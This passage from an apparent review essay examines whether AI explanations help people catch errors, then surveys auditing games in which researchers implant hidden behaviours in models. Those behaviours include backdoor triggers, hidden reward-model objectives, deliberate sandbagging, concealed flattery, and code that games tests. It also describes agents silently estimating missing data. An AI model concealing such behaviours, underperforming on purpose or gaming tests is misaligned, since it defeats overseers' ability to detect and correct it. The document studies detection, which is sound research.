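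0.6 × 26.7 + 0.4 × 20.0 = 16 + 8 = 24 points.

Two-thirds of the gain came from people accepting right answers more often. They also caught more wrong answers, which is unusual. By contrast, the radiologists who saw heatmaps accepted good advice more often but overruled bad advice slightly less often.

The gain in recovery is less certain than the gain in accuracy. There were 38 recoveries out of 80 compared with 22 out of 80, a difference of about 2.7 standard errors if the answers are independent, and all the errors came from just ten questions, four of them per person. Cohen and colleagues also print identical test statistics for recovery and accuracy, so one of the two may be a copying error. They report pairwise comparisons only for accuracy, which was higher with the model's explanations than with any of the three alternatives. Nobody answered the LSAT questions unaided, so it is unclear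 how many errors people would have avoided without AI.

The questions were probably new to most of the students. But the researchers did not sort the model's mistakes by type or ask whether participants had seen similar ones before, so the study can't show whether the kinds of error were also new to them.

The same team found a different pattern with visual puzzles, in which people infer the missing panel in a grid of shapes. A hundred students attempted ten puzzles each, and the AI was again right on six. Accuracy was 24.6% for people working alone and 53.5% to 60.5% for the four groups with AI. Error recovery was lowest with written explanations (16.2%), here by the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and highest with probabilities from a specialised neural network (37.5%), although the differences between the groups were not quite significant (p = 0.055).

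In a smaller study, 27 people saw the AI's answer and then an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the answer, then stayed about the same (48.8%) when they saw the explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that verbal explanations suit verbal problems, while a reader has to translate a description of shapes back into a picture. But the tasks also differed in the model used, the quality of its explanations and the instructions it received, so the experiments can't separate these possible causes. The researchers asked the model for a sentence or two about every option in the LSAT questions, but asked it to explain only the best choice in the puzzles. LSAT participants could therefore compare the options, much like the people who saw arguments for and against several legal labels.

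### When checking is cheaper than solving

Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations help with some tasks and not others because an explanation is useful to the extent that it lets a person check the AI's answer with less effort than solving the problem from scratch. Their main example is a maze. Finding out whether there is a way through can take a long search, but if the AI draws a route, anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall.

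Checking can expose a wrong answer without supplying the right one. Let A be the AI's accuracy, H the accuracy of the person working alone, and c the chance that a check exposes a wrong answer. If the person accepts every answer that passes the check, solves the rest unaided and never rejects a right answer,

accuracy = A + (1 − A) × c × H.

Fok and Weld give the example of an AI that is right 10% of the time and a person who is right 80% of the time. If the person catches every AI error (c = 1), together they are right 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% of the time, so even a poor AI adds a little. In this model, the person corrects a share c × H of the AI's errors, where H is the person's own accuracy. A reviewer who catches every error will still correct few of them if the problems are hard.

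On this view, an explanation doesn't have to describe how the AI reached its answer. A route through the maze is equally easy to check however the AI found it. Fok and Weld limit this argument to single decisions. An auditor who wants to know how a model will behave in other cases needs an accurate description of its reasoning.

Fok and Weld also classified 29 combinations of task and explanation from earlier studies. They judged that the explanation let people check the AI's answer in five, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The pair did better in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also did so when the person saw just the AI's answer and its confidence. Because Fok and Weld made these judgements about published studies, the pattern is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

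The account is hard to test, as an earlier experiment with LSAT questions shows. Fok and Weld included it in their list and judged that its explanations did not allow checking. Cohen and colleagues reused its expert explanations and found that the model's own explanations worked much better. The model's explanations may have been easier to check, but nobody measured this independently of the result. A proper test would measure how long people take to check an answer and how long they take to solve the problem, then use those times to predict which explanations will help.

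### What the account implies for novel failures

Fok and Weld point out that people can check an answer only if they know enough about the task to recognise a correct one. They don't test novel failures, but their account suggests that a reviewer needs a standard that still applies to the new case to catch a novel failure.

The rules of logic and arithmetic still apply when a failure is new. If a model makes a new kind of mistake in a logic puzzle, some line of its argument won't follow from the lines before it. A reader who checks each line can find the mistake without having been warned about it.

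A new kind of fraud may offer nothing comparable. Suppose the explanation for approving a purchase cites a long card history and a matching address. The analyst can confirm both facts, but that doesn't expose the fraud if criminals have just learned to exploit old accounts with matching addresses. Similarly, a doctor can confirm that a scan fits the description of a known disease without knowing that a new disease looks the same. In both cases c is close to zero, although every statement in the explanation is true.

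Explanations also help less when the AI claims that something is absent. A valid route proves that a maze has a way through, but an invalid one doesn't prove that there is none. An explanation can likewise point to a tumour, but to check that a scan is clear, the radiologist has to search all of it, which is the original task. In many of the most dangerous novel failures, the AI reports that nothing is wrong.

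If this inference is correct, reviewers should do well when an error is visible in the text and breaks a rule they know, but badly when the error lies in something the AI left out or never looked for.

### Errors planted in lines of reasoning

A reasoning trace is the steps a language model writes before its final answer. In a survey for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), eight of nine experienced users said they sometimes or often review such traces. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested which layout makes errors easiest to find.

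The researchers used GPT-5 to answer questions in arithmetic, logic and general knowledge in six formats. One gave the answer directly, and another worked through the problem step by step. A third showed the reasoning behind the most common of five answers. The other three wrote a plan first, split the problem into smaller questions, or adapted a template from earlier solutions. The researchers kept only problems that the model answered correctly in every format, then planted a single error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, in some of the traces.

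The researchers recruited fifty participants in classes at their university. In the error-finding task, each person saw one problem in all six formats, and some of these versions contained an error.

| Format | Preferred it overall | Saw an error in a correct trace | Located the planted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Step by step | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Most common of five answers | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
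| Plan first | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Smaller questions | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| Template | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

People located almost every error in the plain step-by-step traces but little more than half of those in the format they liked best. Lim and colleagues conclude that people's preference for a format is a poor guide to how well it supports checking. This fits the fraud analysts' experience, but the numbers are small. False-alarm rates of 7.7% and 19.2% could be two and five mistakes out of 26. The mix of tasks also differed between formats, because the researchers planted errors in the general-knowledge questions only for the smaller-questions and template formats.

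The high success rate with step-by-step traces fits the account of checking, since readers can redo the arithmetic. But unlike working reviewers, participants saw the same problem several times, often with a correct version among the six, so they could find an error by comparing traces.

The errors were also of familiar types. After locating an error, participants chose its type from a list that included "incorrect calculation", "incorrect premise" and "missing reasoning step", but the researchers never planted a missing step. Missing steps would have been a harder test, because a reader can redo every written step and still not notice that one is missing.

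### Errors in AI agents' logs

Missing steps are a common problem when people review AI agents, which carry out tasks through many actions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser and logs its actions with text and screenshots. Each study involved 12 employees of a large technology company.

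In one task from the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they visited four times a year. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it instead. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of them worked out the correct answer.

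The second study tested three ways to summarise a finished run. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's actions, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each type of summary covered different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference.

People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". A sensible plan is easy to recognise but doesn't show that the agent carried out each step properly. An agent could fail in a new way while following a familiar plan, and a summary of the plan would hide the failure.

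For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the checklist to the full log and linked each item to the relevant evidence. They compared this interface with the ordinary log on runs by a GPT-5-based agent. Participants took about 230 seconds to catch an error with the new interface and 271 with the ordinary log. Overall accuracy was 77.1% with the new interface and 72.9% with the ordinary log, a difference of two judgements out of 48.

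The published averages show where those two judgements came from. Participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. The new one only reduced the number of right answers they rejected, from two to zero. It therefore did not improve detection in this study, which was too small to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

When participants accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new interface (an average of 4.8 out of 7) than with the old one (3.6). The design may have contributed to this, because the researchers prepared the checklist from the agent's own account. If the log wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the checklist showed a green tick beside it.

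Participants also had trouble judging whether the agent had looked in enough places. One could check individual facts but said of the search as a whole, "I can't really check that". This weakness is to be expected from the account of checking, because a log lists the pages an agent visited but not the better ones it missed.

The errors arose in real runs, and nobody told participants what kinds to expect. Some were probably new to them, but the researchers didn't record which. Eight of the 12 people in the second study had also taken part in the first, so they had already seen the agent make mistakes. All the groups had some version of the log, so the studies can't show whether a log is better than the answer alone.

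### Claims with the evidence at hand

Reviewers can check an answer more directly if they have the evidence behind it. In *Show me the evidence*, 208 crowdworkers reviewed an AI's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. The AI was wrong about half of them. Everyone saw its verdict, a percentage for its certainty, and two documents they could open on the same screen. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, and another read why the AI was more or less certain. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

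People followed the AI's wrong verdicts 39.5% of the time with verdict explanations, 32.1% with uncertainty explanations and 35.5% with neither. The type of explanation had no significant effect on how often people followed the AI, whether it was right or wrong.

This is roughly what one would expect if checking is what matters, because every group could already check. The explanations mostly changed how people checked. Of the participants without an explanation, 83% opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55% to 57% of those with one. The explanations quoted the documents, and some people apparently treated the quotations as enough. That saves effort when the quotations are representative, but a reader who relies on them alone won't see a contradictory passage that the AI overlooked.

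The researchers also asked participants whether they had come across each claim before, which makes this one of the few studies to record any kind of novelty. The claim was completely new to the participant in 58% of cases. The table shows how often people used the AI's verdict, whether it was right or wrong.

| What participants saw | Claim new to them | Some earlier knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 55.7% | 53.5% |
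| Verdict explanation | 59.2% | 55.3% |
| Uncertainty explanation | 52.6% | 50.8% |

Familiarity with a claim didn't significantly affect how often people followed the AI. People who didn't know a claim found verdict explanations more useful than no explanation, but the figures combine good and bad advice, so they don't show whether these people caught more errors. A claim can also be new to a reader when the AI makes an ordinary mistake, such as misreading a document. The study therefore provides little evidence about novel failures in the AI's reasoning.

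### Contracts and disputed answers

*On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar task given to people with legal training. Participants had up to seven minutes to decide whether a non-disclosure agreement supported a statement, contradicted it or did not discuss it. They could see a fine-tuned language model's answer and confidence. The explanations were highlighted words or influential training examples, so the study is only indirect evidence about written reasons.

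Every group scored more than nine points below the model alone on F1, the accuracy measure from the toxicity experiments. The researchers conclude that AI help, with or without explanations, did not let people work faster without doing worse. They suspect that an expert who has spent long enough on a contract to judge the model's answer has already done most of the work, so that checking, in Fok and Weld's terms, takes nearly as much effort as solving.

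When the model was wrong, people given no explanations reached the right answer in 26.9% of cases, compared with 14.8% for those given highlights and 15.4% for those given training examples. All three groups received feedback after each case. Chance could easily explain the drop, since the first two percentages are consistent with seven cases out of 26 and four out of 27. The researchers did not record whether any of the model's mistakes were of a kind new to participants.

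In a follow-up, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues warned 43 people that the model had most likely got their cases wrong, without saying how. Some participants said the highlights helped them find the relevant clause even though the model had drawn the wrong conclusion from it. This can help when the contract discusses the subject, but if the right answer is "not discussed", the reader still has to search the whole document.

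Participants in the follow-up seemed unable to correct the model, with an F1 score of only 34.2%, but much of the problem was that the answer key marked defensible answers as wrong. One of the researchers reviewed 29 of the cases and changed the official answer in 11, which raised the participants' score on those 29 cases from 34.9% to 79.4%.

An experiment on novel failures could easily run into the same problem. Many of the cases a model gets wrong are unusual or ambiguous, and experts have had less chance to agree on the right answers to those. Unless researchers recheck the answers, they may count a reviewer's correct objection as a mistake.

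## Auditing neural networks for undisclosed behaviours

In an auditing game, one group of researchers trains a behaviour into a model, and a second group, the auditors, tries to find it with whatever tools the rules allow. This avoids disputes about the right answer, because the first group knows what it trained in. Nobody tells the auditors what the behaviour is, so the failure is novel to them, although the game's designers had to think of it before they could implant it. Auditors in most games also know that there is something to find, unlike an engineer checking an ordinary model.

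### Choosing a fault from a list or naming it

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) ran a user study with 1,000 people. The researchers implanted 12 faults in an image classifier, each making the model give an unrelated label when a certain trigger was in the picture. One fault made the model label pictures containing a fork as cicadas. Four triggers were everyday objects like the fork, four were small patches such as a smiley face, and four were visual styles, such as a jellybean texture across the whole picture.

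Heatmaps can reveal a trigger only in a picture that contains it, as with the hospital tag. When the researchers supplied such pictures, most of the 16 feature-attribution methods they tried still struggled to locate the patches better than a simple edge detector. The user study therefore tested feature synthesis, in which software builds new images that push the model towards a chosen label. If the images for "cicada" are full of prongs, a viewer may guess that the trigger is a fork.

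Each participant saw images from one of nine synthesis methods, or from all nine together, and picked the trigger from eight options. Guessing would give 12.5%, and the best single method led to the right choice 49% of the time. If people either recognised the trigger or guessed at random, the share who recognised it, r, satisfies

r + (1 − r)/8 = 0.49,

which gives r ≈ 42%. No method was generally successful with styles.

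Participants had to recognise the fault, which is easier than discovering it. The right answer was always on the list, and the researchers had already narrowed the search from 1,000 labels to the affected one.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a later competition with a harder task. The same model contained four more faults with secret triggers, and entrants had to name the triggers themselves. The five entries made 20 guesses, and 15 were right. Two entries found all four triggers: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant.

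Experts with good tools can therefore name a fault that nobody has described to them, but these entrants knew how many faults there were and, apparently, which label each one affected. A working auditor would not know either. *TextCAVs* (2024) describes one of the two fully successful methods, which measures how strongly a model responds to any concept the user types in. The method's automated version also compared the faulty model with a normal one, which an auditor rarely has.

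Some wrong guesses were things an ordinary model might also associate with the label, such as boxing gloves for "punching bag" and a barrel for "drum". A tool that lists a model's associations with a label will include many sensible ones, and the auditor still has to pick out the faulty one.

### Human teams and a hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues played the game with a language model in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). The implanted objective was to get high scores from the reward model, the software that rates a model's answers during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams did so by inspecting features in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary.

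This auditing game is some of the best evidence that people can use an explanation of a model's internals to find a fault they were not told about. It doesn't show how much the autoencoder's features contributed, because the autoencoder was one of several techniques in the game and four teams are too few to compare one tool with another.

Human auditors had less success in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), where some models deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access, which lets auditors see a model's inputs and outputs but not its internals, was not enough to identify those models. The auditors did not use sparse autoencoders, because training one for each model would have taken too long. The researchers tried some afterwards, when they already knew the answers, and disagreed about how much the autoencoders would have helped.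 A suspicious feature is much easier to notice in a long list when the reader knows what the model is hiding.

Auditors can't repeat a game once they know the answer, so researchers have started using AI agents instead. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent from 2025 that solved the Marks game in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on early hypotheses, as some practitioners did when they examined the faulty bird classifier. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Ten independent attempts would include at least one success about 75% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁰), so either the agents shared blind spots or the pooling discarded some correct answers.

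### AuditBench and its AI investigator

AuditBench, released in February 2026, uses an AI investigator on a much larger scale. It consists of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model from 2024. Each version has one of 14 implanted behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and does not disclose it when asked. The researchers trained the four versions with each behaviour in different ways.

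The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It questioned each model, sometimes with an extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the behaviour. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 investigations of each model with each tool, for a total of 896 per tool. No human auditors took part, so the results show which tools help this AI agent, not which would help a person.

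The agent with no extra tool serves as the condition without explanations.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| One of three prompting tools, which the agent operated itself | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| The same three tools, with a second model writing many varied prompts | 51.6% to 58.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
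| A tool that pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The most successful tools were black-box. They gave the agent many more examples of the model's behaviour to examine, but they don't explain anything about the model.

White-box tools, which read or alter a model's internal activity, had mixed results. Some models had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, and others from example conversations. On the easier models taught with documents, five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9%. The honesty tool did 11 points worse than chat alone, while the other four averaged about 51%. On similar models taught with conversations, white-box tools made almost no difference. On the models most resistant to questioning, they lowered success by 3.5 points for those taught with documents and 3.8 points for those taught with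 conversations.

Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, but they helped a lot on one of the models that were sceptical of AI regulation when users asked about specific laws. The agent found this behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder's output included features about AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. The agent succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity, and in 15 with each of two of the prompting tools. *Activation Oracles* (2025) had already reported that these oracles beat other interpretability tools at uncovering secrets implanted in models.

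In another case, the implanted behaviour was to write code that passes the given tests without solving the problem. The autoencoder showed features related to competitive programming, but the agents didn't use this evidence. They asked generic coding questions and missed the behaviour.

Extra material could also distract the agent, much as the coefficients seem to have distracted people pricing apartments. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them. With the summaries, agents found an implanted concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 without them. But the summaries helped with models that agreed with users' mistakes, raising the number of successful runs from 17 to 41.

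It is unclear how far these results apply to people. A person would read far less of the tools' output than an agent can, but might ask better questions about the programming features. Anthropic has also run a blind game in which a human auditor worked with an AI agent, an arrangement AuditBench did not test.

The scoring makes the success rates look better than they would in a real audit. Every model had an implanted behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often an agent would wrongly report one in a normal model. The scoring also didn't penalise the agent for its nine or more wrong guesses, which a real auditor would have to investigate. The researchers developed their tools on 12 of the 56 models, so the behaviours in those models were not entirely new to them.

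### Implanted and natural behaviours

Every auditing game assumes that finding an implanted behaviour is similar to finding one that arose by accident, which may not be true. Implanted behaviours usually come from intensive training on one narrow subject, which can leave unusually clear traces inside the model. Casper and colleagues warned in 2023 that their planted triggers might be much easier to find than real bugs.

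Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the training method matters. They gave small language models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. For each quirk, they trained several versions using different methods, all of which showed the quirk about equally often. An AI investigator then tried to identify the quirk using activation oracles.

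On average, the investigator was right 41.1% of the time for models trained directly on the quirk, 16.3% for models that had picked it up by imitating another model's answers, and 10.8% for models that had learned it as part of a broader, more realistic stage of training. The tools worked best when they could compare the model with an earlier version that lacked the quirk. A tool's success in one auditing game is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another model with the same behaviour, and even weaker evidence that it will find a fault nobody planted.

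Karvonen, Ong and colleagues studied natural behaviours directly in *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026). Their test is based on the idea that a good explanation should help someone predict what a model will do when its input changes. In one example, the language model Gemma 3 27B read a function called randomNum(max, min) and described its range wrongly in 26 of 30 responses. One possible explanation is that the names "max" and "min" misled it. If so, renaming them should remove the mistake. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30 responses.

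An AI investigator found thousands of such behaviours, mostly in response to real users' prompts, and tested possible causes by editing the prompts. The researchers used the results to write claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurred. A claim counted as true if the rate changed by at least 50 percentage points and as false if it changed by 15 or less.

A second AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, then estimated the probability that each claim was true. In one condition it saw only the conversation and the proposed edit. In the others it could also use activation oracles, a sparse autoencoder or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes a model's internal activity in English. The researchers scored the estimates by how often a true claim received a higher probability than a false one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking would score 1.

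None of the tools improved the predictions. For Gemma, the score changed by between −0.012 and +0.004 in every setting the researchers tried, and every uncertainty interval included zero. Predictors from OpenAI and Google gave the same overall result. The tools sometimes improved the predictor's individual answers, but about as often they misled it or missed the relevant information.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest why the same kinds of tools have done better in auditing games. An implanted behaviour often shows up as something out of place. For example, a tool may detect a model's secret word in its internal activity when nobody in the conversation has mentioned it. The cause of a natural behaviour is more often an ordinary part of the prompt, such as a parameter name. The tools' descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. Among claims where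 the edit did change the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated a causal link for only 0.6%.

The researchers overstate the contrast with auditing games, since sparse autoencoders gave little overall benefit in AuditBench too. Their test also differs from an audit in ways other than the behaviour's origin. Another model had already noticed the behaviour and proposed a cause, so the predictor only had to judge that proposal. Every behaviour in the test had a cause that a simple edit could confirm, but auditors need explanations most when no such check exists. As in AuditBench, the results concern AI models and may not hold for people.

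### Sparse autoencoders as a search tool

Reviewers may need different tools to judge a proposed cause than to find an unknown one. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that sparse autoencoders are much better suited to open-ended search than to detecting something the user can already name.

A user who wants to know whether a text mentions dogs can ask a language model or train a classifier on examples. A sparse autoencoder has a disadvantage in this task because it captures the model's internal activity only approximately. If the user instead wants to know what makes people click on a headline, they have no single concept to test. The autoencoder can supply thousands of candidate concepts, and software can select those that best predict clicks.

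"Unknown" in this argument means that the user can't name the answer in advance, even if it turns out to be a familiar idea such as surprise. Such a tool could therefore help with failures that are new to the reviewer, but not those missing from its dictionary.

Peng and colleagues support the distinction with earlier studies. Across 113 tasks that involved detecting a known concept, classifiers built on a sparse autoencoder did no better than classifiers built directly on the language model's internal activity. Asking a model to include a chosen concept in its answers worked better than adjusting the matching feature. In open-ended tasks, autoencoders produced more statistically significant hypotheses about headlines and political speeches than other methods did, and human raters found those hypotheses more helpful. Another study used closely related tools to discover that a language model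 writing a couplet internally represented the word "rabbit" before it began the second line.

An imperfect tool is more useful for search because the user can check what it suggests. If a feature seems to show that headlines about protests attract more clicks, a researcher can label the headlines and compare their click counts. This fits Fok and Weld's account of why some explanations help. But none of this evidence came from people looking for faults in a model. Peng and colleagues propose auditing as a future use.

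Later results give the argument only limited support. AuditBench requires an open-ended search, but sparse autoencoders rarely helped its agent, except in cases like the one about AI regulation. Szablewski and colleagues left sparse autoencoders out of their main results because they found so little valid signal from them. The human teams in the Marks game are still the best example in favour of the argument.

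In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared the autoencoder with a simpler method for finding differences between two models' answers to 1,000 ordinary prompts. The simpler method used a language model to describe the differences, then grouped similar descriptions. The two methods did about equally well. Both detected that one model gave risky financial advice. Both missed another model's implanted assumption that users are women, which neither could have found because it never surfaced in the answers they examined.

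The same study also found differences that nobody had implanted. Both methods revealed that a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables than the stable version, an undocumented change. A manual check confirmed that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. The finding is harmless, but it shows that automated search can find a natural change before anyone suspects it, even without an autoencoder.

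Natural-language autoencoders helped researchers trace a more serious, naturally occurring fault in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Šekrst and Geld (2026) recount in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the tool's descriptions suggested the model was treating the user as Russian. This led Anthropic's researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

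Šekrst and Geld warn against reading such descriptions as reports of what a model believes. Training rewards a description when a second model can reconstruct the original internal activity from it. A description can allow this without being true, as long as it distinguishes one internal state from another. This mattered less in the Russian case because the researchers could inspect the training data and confirm the fault.

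Karvonen and colleagues question whether auditors need such tools to suggest causes. They described four behaviours from published work on natural-language autoencoders, including the switch to Russian, to two older Claude models and asked them to guess the causes. For every behaviour, both models named the published cause within their first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. The researchers think a leading model would rarely need more than 10 to 100 guesses to get roughly the right cause of an unexpected behaviour, and that telling right guesses from wrong ones is the more important problem.

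A long list of guesses makes checking harder. Suppose an auditor tests 100 possible causes, one of which is right, and the test wrongly confirms 5% of the others. The auditor will be left with about five false causes as well as the true one, and will need better evidence to tell which is true.

The guessing experiment may overstate how easy it is to guess the right cause, since the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the answers. More importantly, the models worked from descriptions of what had gone wrong. An auditor facing a novel failure may not yet have noticed anything wrong, and so would have no behaviour to ask about.
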